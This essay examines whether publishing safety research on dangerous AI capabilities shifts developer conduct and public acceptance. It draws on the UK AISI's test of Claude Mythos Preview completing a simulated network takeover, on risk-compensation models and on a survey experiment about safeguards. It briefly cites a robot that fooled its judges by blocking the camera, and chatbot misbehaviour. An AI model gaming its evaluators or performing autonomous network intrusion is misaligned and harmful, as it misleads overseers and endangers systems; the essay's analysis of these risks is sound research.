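# Does publishing safety research on dangerous AI capabilities change what developers do and what the public accepts?

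## What could publishing this research change, and for whom?

AI companies train general-purpose models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some capabilities that these models have, or may soon have, could cause severe harm if people misuse them or if a model acts against its developer's intentions. These dangerous capabilities include breaking into computer networks, helping to make weapons and automating AI research. Safety research measures them, demonstrates them as a warning, or builds defences against them. Government institutes, universities and developers (the companies and laboratories that train advanced models) all do this research.

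Critics say that publishing this research makes dangerous capabilities seem normal to build and draws attention away from restraint, meaning decisions not to build, train or release something, or to do so later or in a limited form. Defenders say that publishing gets flaws fixed and makes developers more careful. Others doubt that it changes much.

### One test, three audiences

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main test is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.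 It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. AISI expected more models to have these capabilities.

Anthropic made its main decision, to limit access to the model, before AISI published. Willison's blog post of 7 April, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quoted the company as saying it did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped eventually to deploy models of this class "at scale". According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave access to launch partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and repair flaws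 first. On 9 June it released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, which according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) passes risky cyber and biology requests to a weaker model. A developer in Anthropic's position could treat AISI's result as a reason to hold back or as a specification of what its safeguards must stop before it can sell the model, and these events fit both readings.

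On 14 April, Anthropic's rival OpenAI moved towards wider access by announcing GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of verified individuals to its access programme with Anthropic's roughly 40 organisations. However, OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to vetted users at first. Judging by Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, OpenAI's chief executive was unimpressed by the warnings. A rival might therefore see a published test as evidence of danger, a score to beat, or an advertisement for a competitor's product.

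What readers learn about a safety test depends a good deal on the outlet. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the successful takeover and put the absence of defenders in its third key point. Tom Quinn's article on the same test for the technology site DIGIT opened by saying that the jury was still out. The Decoder's readers probably end up more worried. It is much harder to guess whether they then want such models stopped or feel relieved that a government institute is testing them.

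### Three kinds of safety research

Measurement estimates how much of a capability a model has, usually through a capability evaluation, a structured test of whether the model can perform a dangerous task. AISI's network simulation is one example. Results can reassure as well as alarm, but a reassuring result is weaker evidence because a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability in question. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulation, which involved industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so the failure reveals little about its skill with the industrial ones. More generally, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

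A warning demonstration aims to convince people that a danger is real. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends videos and interactive demonstrations for policymakers, company leaders and the public, with the test results attached as evidence of rigour. An early example is Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news because they thought it helped to mimic what a malicious actor would do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the team also hoped to contribute to protective tools.

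Defence tries to reduce the harm directly. Project Glasswing does this by repairing software that a model might attack, and Fable 5's safeguards do it by keeping the model from answering. Repairs help against any developer's model, while safeguards are often what allows a developer to release its own. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that general access would need highly robust safeguards, which, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built.

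### Five possible effects

Publication might signal, intentionally or not, that a capability is legitimate to build because responsible people are working on its safety. The public might respond to such a signal. In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, a majority thought that AI at the level of human experts should either never be developed or be developed only once someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. People who would accept it on that condition may see published safety work as progress towards meeting it. Companies can exploit this. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on AI safety benchmarks, describes firms that present gains in capability as gains in safety to look responsible.

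An experiment could test whether reading about safety work makes people more willing to see a dangerous capability built. Two similar groups would read about the same capability, and only one would also read about the safety work. Greater acceptance in that group would support the effect, but it would also be a sensible response if the safety work is good. The critics' case would be stronger if acceptance rose just as much when the safety work was weak.

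Research can also displace attention. People can become more worried about a capability but stop thinking about restraint as they shift their concern to filters, audits and patches. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which misbehaved in public in 2023. They argue that Microsoft could have used existing techniques to make it behave better, and that its failure to do so may have been good for the world, since the episode caused little harm and spread awareness of a problem that those techniques might not solve in stronger systems. That is conjecture, but it shows how a successful repair could remove the visible reason for a larger debate. Evidence of displacement would be that, after encountering the research, the same people support technical safeguards more and delay or prohibition less, rather than supporting both more.

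Publishing research on a dangerous capability could also lead someone to pursue it who would otherwise have overlooked it, a risk known as an attention hazard. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues warn that published test results could spur investment in offensive cyber programmes, and recall a remark that in the 1940s the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. They add that a competitor who learns from a rival's results that it has fallen behind may cut corners to catch up. Guest and colleagues point out that concern about large-scale AI risk contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They also think that more discussion of such risk may now have little extra effect, because AI's potential power already gets so much attention. Good evidence of an attention hazard would be records in which a developer or government that had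 no programme names a publication as its reason for starting one. If a developer already at work sped up after a publication, that would be weaker evidence, since it may have been reacting to a rival's product.

Most safety researchers hope their work will lead developers to repair flaws or show restraint. In the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues set out, a worrying result leads the developer to delay or pause a training run, change the training method, train a smaller model, or narrow the release. An unscheduled change of plan that follows the result and addresses the particular flaw would be evidence that the research had an effect. Repair and restraint are worth recording separately because a repair can end a period of restraint. It can also lead to risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once a safety measure has made each unit of risky activity less dangerous.

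Publication might also change nothing. This is the hardest of the five possibilities to establish, because a lack of evidence for an effect could also mean that nobody has looked for one properly. Establishing it would take either a study that finds no shift despite being large enough to detect a modest one, or evidence that developers made plans before the research and carried them out unchanged.

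A single paper can have more than one of these effects. A published test might slow the company that built the model, speed up a competitor and leave public opinion unchanged.

The five effects above concern what developers choose to do and what the public will accept, and a paper could have any of them without containing a usable technical detail. Whether a paper gives attackers useful knowledge is a separate question, which Shevlane and Dafoe address by weighing how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

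### Why the question is hard to answer

OpenAI's announcement of 14 April came a week after Anthropic's, but it may not have been a response. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched OpenAI's access programme, is dated 5 February. The April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), says that the company began evaluating its models' cyber capabilities in 2023 and was preparing for more capable models over the next few months. The Mythos news may have brought the April release forward by a few weeks, or it may have had no effect. Nobody can know which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the research had not been published.

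Research can change a company's plans even if the company never publishes it. Anthropic, for example, would have learned from its own tests of Mythos Preview even if it had kept the results private. Publishing adds the effect on everyone else, and any pressure they then put on the company. Withholding one paper may make no difference, because another group will soon publish something similar, but a whole field's habit of publishing may make a large difference. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

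The effect of publication is also hard to isolate because research clusters where a capability is already close. AISI has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 because models kept improving. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. With two developers this close together, we would expect a burst of papers to be followed by a burst of capable models even if no developer had read the papers.

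Developers also publish much of the research themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, counted nine papers on safety evaluations among those companies' publications. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a long system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) with sections on cyber capability and autonomy. This arrangement makes sense, mainly because the developer has the deepest access to its own model, but it means that one company decides what to test, what to publish and whether to release. If companies that publish a lot of safety research also release more cautiously, the research may have made them cautious, or they may do more research because they were already cautious. They also have products to sell, so Altman's jibe about marketing is hard to dismiss outright, even though he is a competitor.

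### Which evidence deserves more weight

A randomised experiment is the best way to answer the narrow question of whether publication caused a change. Chance decides who reads about the research, so any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the reading. These experiments suit the public, although what volunteers say minutes after reading a paragraph may change within a week. Developers are harder to study this way because nobody can randomly decide which of a handful of rival companies see a published paper.

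The next kind of evidence is a comparison of firms, countries or newspaper audiences that the research reached with similar ones that it did not. Its weakness is that the groups may differ in ways other than their exposure to the research.

The next strongest evidence is a dated case, which reconstructs who knew what and when. Dates are better for ruling out a cause than for proving one. AISI's publication cannot have caused a restriction that Anthropic had already announced, whatever AISI may have told the company in private. Opinion trends are about as strong as dated cases. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, but too much happened that year to attribute the change to any one publication. A single poll is weaker still. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from another campaign group, surveyed voters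 after the Mythos restriction, but without an earlier poll or a comparison group it cannot show that the restriction changed anyone's opinion.

Stated motives are weaker evidence than dates. OpenAI says its wider access follows from a principle of democratised access, but companies naturally give flattering reasons for what they do. A motive is more believable when admitting it harms the speaker, or when it appears in a document written before the argument began.

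Models come last, whether they use equations or careful reasoning about incentives. They can show that an effect is possible and under what assumptions, which helps in deciding where to look. Guest and colleagues offer a model of this kind for how safety work might backfire, and they acknowledge that they made no rigorous attempt to rank the problems they describe.

Applying this ordering takes judgment. An excellent experiment on members of the public is only indirect evidence about a board of directors, and one company's well-documented decision may be better evidence about developers than a thousand survey responses.

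### Three stages of a capability

The choices that a publication can influence depend on when it comes out. If nobody has started building the capability, developers can decide not to. A developer that is already building it can stop, slow down or change the training. Once a developer has made a model with the capability available, it can restrict access or withdraw the model, and outsiders can fix the systems the model is good at attacking.

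The boundaries between these stages are blurry. Shevlane and colleagues note that developers can produce models with dangerous capabilities unintentionally, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with software. So "nobody is building it" has to mean that nobody is training a model likely to acquire the capability, which is a much stricter condition than nobody wanting it. The stage can also differ between companies. In April 2026, Anthropic had already given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, while a developer a few months behind had yet to make any decisions about its own version.

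## When would making a capability safer lead developers to take more risk?

When a safeguard lets a developer release a model it would otherwise have kept back, each use of the model becomes less dangerous, but there are many more uses. People end up safer only if the first change outweighs the second, and that depends on how the developer responds. Economists and AI researchers have modeled that response in several ways and identified the conditions that would make risk compensation large.

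### One developer with no rivals

The economist Philip Trammell built a deliberately simple model with a single developer. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then decides how capable a system to build and how widely to deploy it, which the model combines into one number, C. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls survival, is

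P = exp(−C/S)

This probability falls with capability and rises with safety work, and it depends only on the ratio between the two. At C = 0, survival is certain. C = 0 can represent the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, and not necessarily the absence of AI.

The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there is none. Here k is the value it places on life without the risky system, counting catastrophe as zero. Trammell measures capability by the benefit it brings the developer, so one more unit of C adds one unit of value by definition. A positive k means that the developer would rather do without the system than suffer the catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case. Its expected value is

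P(C + k) = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice is C = S − k when S is above k, because the derivative with respect to C, exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], equals zero there. If S is no larger than k, the developer stays at C = 0. When S is above k, putting C = S − k into the first equation gives a survival probability of exp(k/S − 1), which falls as S grows if k is positive.

Suppose k = 2. The last column of the table adds a limit on capability, which comes in below.

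| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival (P) | Survival if C cannot exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

With safety work at S = 2, the developer builds nothing dangerous and everyone survives. Doubling the safety work makes a risky system worth building, and survival drops to about 0.61. Doubling it again lowers survival to about 0.47.

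The developer adds capability until the proportional gain in payoff from a little more, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/S. When S doubles from 4 to 8, C + k must also double from 4 to 8. Since k stays at 2, C triples from 2 to 6, and the ratio of capability to safety work rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Trammell compares safety work to a price cut: each addition to capability lowers survival by less, but the developer adds so much more capability that survival ends up lower.

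The developer is acting rationally. Its expected value rises from 2 to 2.4 to 3.8 as S goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so each round of safety work is an improvement by its own standards. The people who lose are those who care more about survival, and less about the system's benefits, than the developer does.

The result also depends on k. If k is zero, the developer regards life without the system as just as bad as the catastrophe, and survival stays at about 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, safety work raises survival, but from a low base. With k = −2, survival rises from 0.22 to 0.29 as S goes from 4 to 8.

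### How much is fear of the risk holding developers back?

The developer in this model can always gain by adding more capability. Real developers face limits, because at any given time more capability costs more money and eventually stops being worth it. Suppose the developer cannot usefully go beyond C = 2. The move from S = 2 to S = 4 still lowers survival, because the developer goes from building nothing risky to building as much as it can. Further safety gains don't lead it to build more, so at S = 8 it is still at C = 2, and survival rises to about 0.78.

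So compensation should be strong where safety fears keep a developer from doing much of what it otherwise would, and weak where the developer is already going about as far as it can. Trammell's example is aviation. Making aeroplanes safe enough for wide use increased the total number of crashes, because nobody would use them if they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes. Later safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight, and airlines had little reason to offset those gains by flying more recklessly, since that would offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket.

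One reader replied to Trammell that AI developers were not showing much restraint of this kind and might never do so. If they go as fast as they can regardless of risk, safety work can't lead them to take more of it, so the work is simply good. The same reader thought that even if developers were more restrained, the danger would come mainly from whichever one was most optimistic about the risk. Much safety research helps with that by giving developers a shared understanding of how large the risks are.

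Trammell agreed that developers were not showing much restraint at the time, but he thought there was a good chance this would change. Once a developer can build something enormously valuable that might also be catastrophic, it has much more to gain from going further but also more reason to hesitate. He changed his introduction to say that it was not obvious to him whether risk compensation is a big deal for AI. He expected it usually to offset only part of the safety gain, since efforts to make things safer mostly seem to help when someone measures their effects.

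There are now more examples of developers showing restraint. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview and later released a model of the same class with safeguards, which at least fits the pattern of a developer that holds back until safety work lets it proceed. Some developers also paused part of their work in 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capabilities to give safety research time to catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Calling for a slower pace does not mean a company has slowed down, and a company can show restraint over one release while racing to train the next model. Still, it is now harder to argue that safety fears restrain nobody, which makes Trammell's worry more relevant.

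### What happens when the assumptions change

Trammell also tried an alternative to the exponential formula, P = 1 − C²/S, in which the first steps in capability add very little risk. With k = 0, survival again stays fixed regardless of safety work, this time at two thirds. With k = 2, doubling S from 4 to 8 lowers survival from about 0.89 to 0.85. Safety work still backfires, but survival falls much less than under the exponential formula, so the exponential example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

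The model also assumes, less plausibly, that the developer knows the true risk. Suppose the developer believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 2 and S = 4, it builds C = 6 rather than 2, and the probability of survival is 0.22 rather than 0.61. Adding safety work still lowers survival for this developer, so the mistake does not remove the compensation. Compensation gets worse when the developer overestimates how much each addition helps. Trammell therefore prefers safety work whose benefit people underestimate.

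Defence and measurement affect developers differently. Defence raises S, which encourages the developer to go further. An evaluation that corrects an overconfident developer leaves S unchanged and lowers C from 6 to 2. But measurement can also raise C. At S = 8, a developer that believed only half the actual safety work had been done would choose C = 2, with a survival probability of 0.78. An accurate and reassuring test would lead it to raise C to 6, where the survival probability is 0.47.

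The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody knows how productive safety research is, and that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection. Even a developer that wants to judge accurately how much a new safeguard entitles it to do is therefore guessing at one of the main quantities in the calculation.

In Trammell's model, the safety work comes first and the developer then adjusts fully. If the developer has already settled on C = 2 when outsiders raise S from 4 to 8, the probability of survival rises to 0.78 and stays there until the developer's next decision, when it drops to 0.47. The safety work only helps during this lag, and a long enough lag could make it worthwhile overall. The lag also makes compensation hard to see, so a researcher who notices no acceleration in the month after publishing a paper has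 learned very little about the paper's long-run effect. The model also leaves out the possibility that the developer cuts its own safety work because outsiders are doing it.

Finally, the developer might not weigh risks and benefits in this orderly way at all. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses reasonable developers who trade safety against usefulness, and concludes that this model fits some future situations but describes others poorly. How much a safety measure reduces usefulness is one important predictor of whether it is politically feasible, but other factors together may matter more.

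### When other people bear the risk

In Trammell's model, the developer suffers the catastrophe along with everyone else and takes its full harm into account. Guest and colleagues consider developers that get much of the benefit from a system while other people bear much of the risk. Their paper advises governments and foundations that support alignment, by which they mean getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. It describes four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risk.

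They call the one closest to Trammell's model the dangerous valley. To use made-up numbers, suppose that releasing a system would bring a benefit of 10 to its developer and 20 to society as a whole, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the developer and 2,000 for society. The developer gains on average from releasing the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 1%. At a risk of 15%, the developer doesn't release the system, so it harms nobody. If safety work cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases it and society loses 80 on average. If further work cuts the risk to 0.5%, the developer still releases it and society gains 10 on average.

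In this example the system never becomes more capable. All the harm comes from its release, which safety work made attractive to the developer before it was good for everyone else. A half-finished safety programme can therefore be worse than either no programme or a complete one. Guest and colleagues add that the valley can appear earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training, since a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before release. Regulators and anyone else who influences the decision can fall into the valley too.

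Most of the remedies they propose target the cause, the gap between private and public interests. A licensing regime would give the decision to a body that might count closer to the full 2,000. Companies could also commit to sharing profits above a very high threshold. In the numerical example, a developer that gave away half of its benefit would release the system only if the risk were below 5%, which would narrow the valley but not eliminate it.

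Alignment work can also create a false sense of security, which leads people to skip precautions, such as regulation, that they would otherwise have taken. A system may look better behaved than it is. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. In their Bing example, a fix for current systems would have hidden a problem that it might not solve in stronger ones. Companies may also do work mainly to look responsible.

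Better information would help with the false sense of security. Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to test systems, and researchers to say whether a technique is likely to keep working as systems improve. Information alone would help much less with the dangerous valley, because a developer there can fully understand the risk and still accept it. Publishing an accurate evaluation would help there only if someone with different interests could act on it. Guest and colleagues also want developers to keep the power to change or reverse a release, which is useful for both problems.

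Their other two problems have less to do with risk compensation. The first is that alignment work may advance capabilities more than safeguards, since a better-behaved model earns money that can pay for training the next one. A possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They worry less about safety researchers stumbling on ideas that make models more capable, because so many people are already looking for such ideas. The last problem arises when the developer has bad intentions. A totalitarian government that wants AI for mass surveillance benefits if its system reliably does what it is told.

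Guest and colleagues, who described the dangerous valley, nevertheless think alignment work is extremely valuable and should be a priority for many actors. They expect funders could reduce all four problems enough to make their support highly beneficial. This is their judgement, and they do not estimate the size of the effects.

### What competition adds

Unlike airline pilots, racing drivers can win by going slightly faster, so Trammell expects them to turn much of any safety improvement into speed. He reads the research on NASCAR, an American motor racing series, as unusually strong evidence of this. AI companies also have rivals to beat. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), built with a group called Modeling Cooperation, is an interactive model of how rivalry changes the effects of a safety breakthrough.

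In the model, each firm chooses among the combinations of safety and performance that current techniques allow. A breakthrough makes better combinations available, so a firm could be safer at the same level of performance. But it could also trade some of the added safety for more performance and a better chance of beating its rivals, who face the same choice. Competition can lead firms to trade away the entire safety gain, leaving their systems as risky as before.

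The exception is a firm at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive. Such a firm cannot trade extra safety for more performance, so in the model safety improvements always reduce its risk. This is Trammell's limit on C again, and it leads to the odd conclusion that safety research may do the most good when companies are not safety-conscious. Where they are somewhat cautious, small improvements may have no effect on overall safety, and only improvements large enough to push firms up to the boundary are guaranteed to help. The group acknowledges that the model ignores the possibility that safety improvements encourage researchers to move the boundary outwards.

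The two models differ on the worst case, in which safety work increases risk. In Trammell's model, this follows from fairly ordinary assumptions. Modeling Cooperation treats it as an edge case that requires a safety improvement at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins, and calls it highly unlikely to apply in practice. The difference may arise partly because Trammell's lone developer can keep the probability of survival at 1 by not building, and so has a lot of safety to lose. A cautious firm with reckless rivals can't guarantee survival by holding back.

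*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies competing firms that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidizing the safety-conscious firms does not reliably promote safety when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which requiring more safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, but far less than slowing down does. Three companies go from AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. That figure is an input Gan took from someone else's worked example, not an estimate of the real risk. Requiring every company to use 25% for safety reduces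 the chance of catastrophe to 53.6%. Applying the same limit on capability research to all three reduces it to 4.1%, mainly because they then take 69 months instead of 18, which gives safety knowledge time to build up.

Another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, gives a reason to think that safety research could encourage restraint. It has two firms and a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below it. Above it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows, or at least never shrinks, as the leader goes further past the threshold. If that risk is low, only racing is stable, meaning neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour. If it is high, the firms can sustain a slower pace but not a race. At levels in between, either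 could happen.

Making a capability safer can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what the work changes. Work that makes it less deadly to exceed the threshold moves firms towards racing, which is risk compensation. Raising the threshold faster favours a slower pace, because firms can stay within it and still grow quickly, so they give up less by being patient. But even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because one can gain a lead before the other reacts. This is a reason to measure capabilities early and publish the results.

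All these models assume that decision-makers respond to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its data are the choices of 338 people who played a game in pairs, picking safe or unsafe development in each round. Each unsafe choice paid more and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

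Unsafe choices were no less common when the risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round onwards, neither group differed significantly from the 10% group. The other player's behaviour mattered more. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. If developers behave like this, a safeguard that lowers the risk will not lead them to take much more of it, because the risk was not holding them back. But the findings about opponents and falling behind come from unplanned, exploratory analyses, and the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. A company board considering a catastrophe for everyone might give the risk more weight.

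### Fixing the problems that everyone can see

The models so far treat risk as a single quantity, but a developer faces many separate problems, some much easier to notice than others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to debates about AI safety, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that this changes which safety work is worth doing. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow its deployment, while the problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls into a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead anyway.

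Solving a legible problem then removes one of the things delaying deployment. The illegible problems remain, and researchers have less time to work on them. Dai concludes that, for risks to human survival, working on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He thinks the most important task is making illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. Of the three kinds of safety research, he would welcome warnings about overlooked dangers but worry about defences against dangers that everyone already recognises.

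His example of a legible problem is a model that assists with terrorism on request, for instance by helping to build a biological weapon. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate because readers who do not see a problem tend to think it is not real. His follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists among others people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

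Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system just because they could see a problem with it. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that his argument then applies to whichever problems are likely to stop deployment. His argument still holds on those terms, but it may apply to few cases. It also depends again on Trammell's condition that solving a problem cannot speed anything up if the problem was holding nobody back.

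Other replies questioned the split into two kinds of problem, arguing that legibility often comes gradually and that trying to solve a half-understood problem can help people understand it. Some obscure problems also require solving familiar ones first. Dai suggests that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano might make a version of this argument, saying that learning to align current models builds the skills needed to align much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. A less charitable reader suspected that researchers neglect many illegible problems for good reason, and feared that Dai's argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent work.

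Some readers thought that safety researchers already understood all this. One cited a 2023 talk in which the researcher Buck Shlegeris asked what technical work would still improve a developer's plans if the developer was already being as smart as possible about alignment. This reader thought the real disagreement was about which problems developers will notice on their own before they deploy the most powerful systems. Dai doubts they will notice the philosophical ones. Many researchers who work on current models expect the technical problems to become obvious as capabilities grow. If they are right, time is better spent preparing solutions than persuading people that the problems exist.

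## Do safeguards make people more willing to accept a risky AI capability?

Safeguards may affect how much risk developers, employees and the public will accept. Employees can refuse to work on a project, and the public can press governments to stop it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) tested how news of safeguards affects support for an AI project among 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults.

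The experiment concerns an unusual capability, subjective experience. An AI system with subjective experience would perceive and feel things from its own point of view, and might feel pleasure and pain. The safeguards in the experiment protect the AI system from suffering, whereas most safety research is meant to protect people. The two concerns overlap a little, since 59% of the public and 46% of the AI researchers agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience. Still, the experiment is only indirect evidence about capabilities such as hacking.

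### The experiment

In the survey, run in May 2024, respondents imagined that it was 2034 and that they worked at a technology company. In this scenario, they had come to believe that the company's largest model might have subjective experience after interacting with it, talking to the people working on it and doing their own research. Most respondents probably thought this unlikely but not absurd. The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%.

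Each person then read one of three versions, assigned at random. The control version added nothing further. The second added that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the model, and the third added that it did. Everyone then rated how far they would "support or oppose this overall project", from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

| Sample | Safeguards, according to the scenario | Support | Oppose | Mean score |
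|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Not mentioned (control) | 54% | 20% | 0.52 |
| AI researchers | None in place | 22% | 56% | −0.60 |
| AI researchers | In place | 56% | 18% | 0.54 |
| Public | Not mentioned (control) | 42% | 34% | 0.04 |
| Public | None in place | 21% | 60% | −0.70 |
| Public | In place | 48% | 30% | 0.25 |

The remaining respondents were neutral or did not know.

Support is 34 percentage points higher with safeguards than without them among the AI researchers, and about 27 points higher among the public. Most of this gap comes from people turning against a project that lacks safeguards, more than from safeguards winning people over. Support in the control groups is much closer to support in the groups with safeguards. Across both samples, reading that there were no safeguards lowered the mean score by 0.90 points compared with the control, while reading that there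 were some made no significant difference.

Safeguards may still have a small positive effect. Among the public, the mean was 0.21 points higher than in the control group, and given the spread of the answers, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Among the AI researchers, the true difference could be about a quarter of a point in either direction. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase as big as the drop, but not a modest one.

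### Why did good news do so little?

One possible explanation is that people assume a large company takes some precautions, so they learn nothing new from reading that it does but are shocked to read that it takes none. If so, the effect of publishing safety research depends on what the audience already believed. A paper describing a new safeguard would do little to raise support among readers who took safeguards for granted, while a test showing that a safeguard was missing could greatly reduce support for a project. If readers already knew that there were no safeguards, news of one might raise support by closer to the full gap of about one point.

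The wording of the scenarios allows another explanation, because the version with safeguards says both that the model might have painful experiences and that the company is trying to prevent them. The control version mentions neither, although the survey had already defined subjective experience in a way that included pain. Mentioning possible pain could have lowered support by about as much as mentioning the safeguards raised it. The AI researchers' answers partly fit this explanation, as strong support was lower with safeguards than in the control group (15% vs. 22%), and so was strong opposition (4% vs. 8%). However, strong support among the public was higher with safeguards (17% vs. 12%), so the pattern may well be noise. A fourth version that mentioned the possible pain but not the safeguards would distinguish between the two explanations.

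Safety research publications often announce a danger and a remedy together. If the effects of the two messages cancel out, a reader's support may not change even though both messages influenced it.

### How far do the answers carry over to real decisions?

AI researchers' mean score fell by 1.12 points when they read that there were no safeguards, compared with 0.74 for the public. These researchers had published in leading AI venues in 2022 but did not necessarily build the most advanced models, and Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the people who do. Only 6.2% of those who received an invitation took part. The invitation gave the topic only as AI, so the sample is less likely to consist of people with strong views about machine consciousness.

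Respondents who imagine being an employee also risk no salary, shares or launch date by opposing the project. Dreksler and colleagues caution that survey answers may not match how people behave or how they weigh this issue against others. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before, so their answers may also be unstable.

It is also unclear what supporting the "overall project" means. Respondents could not choose to pause it, redesign it or add protections, so a respondent who wanted to continue with better safeguards might reasonably have answered either way. The survey's more general questions suggest that framing matters a good deal. 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, yet in the control group more people supported the project than opposed it. Perhaps people are more lenient towards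 a project that already exists, or one they imagine working on. Support may also have been higher because the model in the scenario only *might* have subjective experience.

Finally, the experiment describes safeguards that a company has already adopted. Published research usually offers much less, such as a technique that works on a small model or a test that no company has agreed to run. Readers would have to believe both that the result is right and that developers will act on it. Experiments on proposals to cool the planet come closer to testing the effect of publication.

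### When is greater acceptance a mistake?

Someone who opposes the project only because the model might suffer has less reason to oppose it if safeguards make suffering less likely, so their answer should change. It is also reasonable to turn against a project that lacks safeguards, because a company that takes no precautions over a model its own staff suspect can suffer may well be careless about other things.

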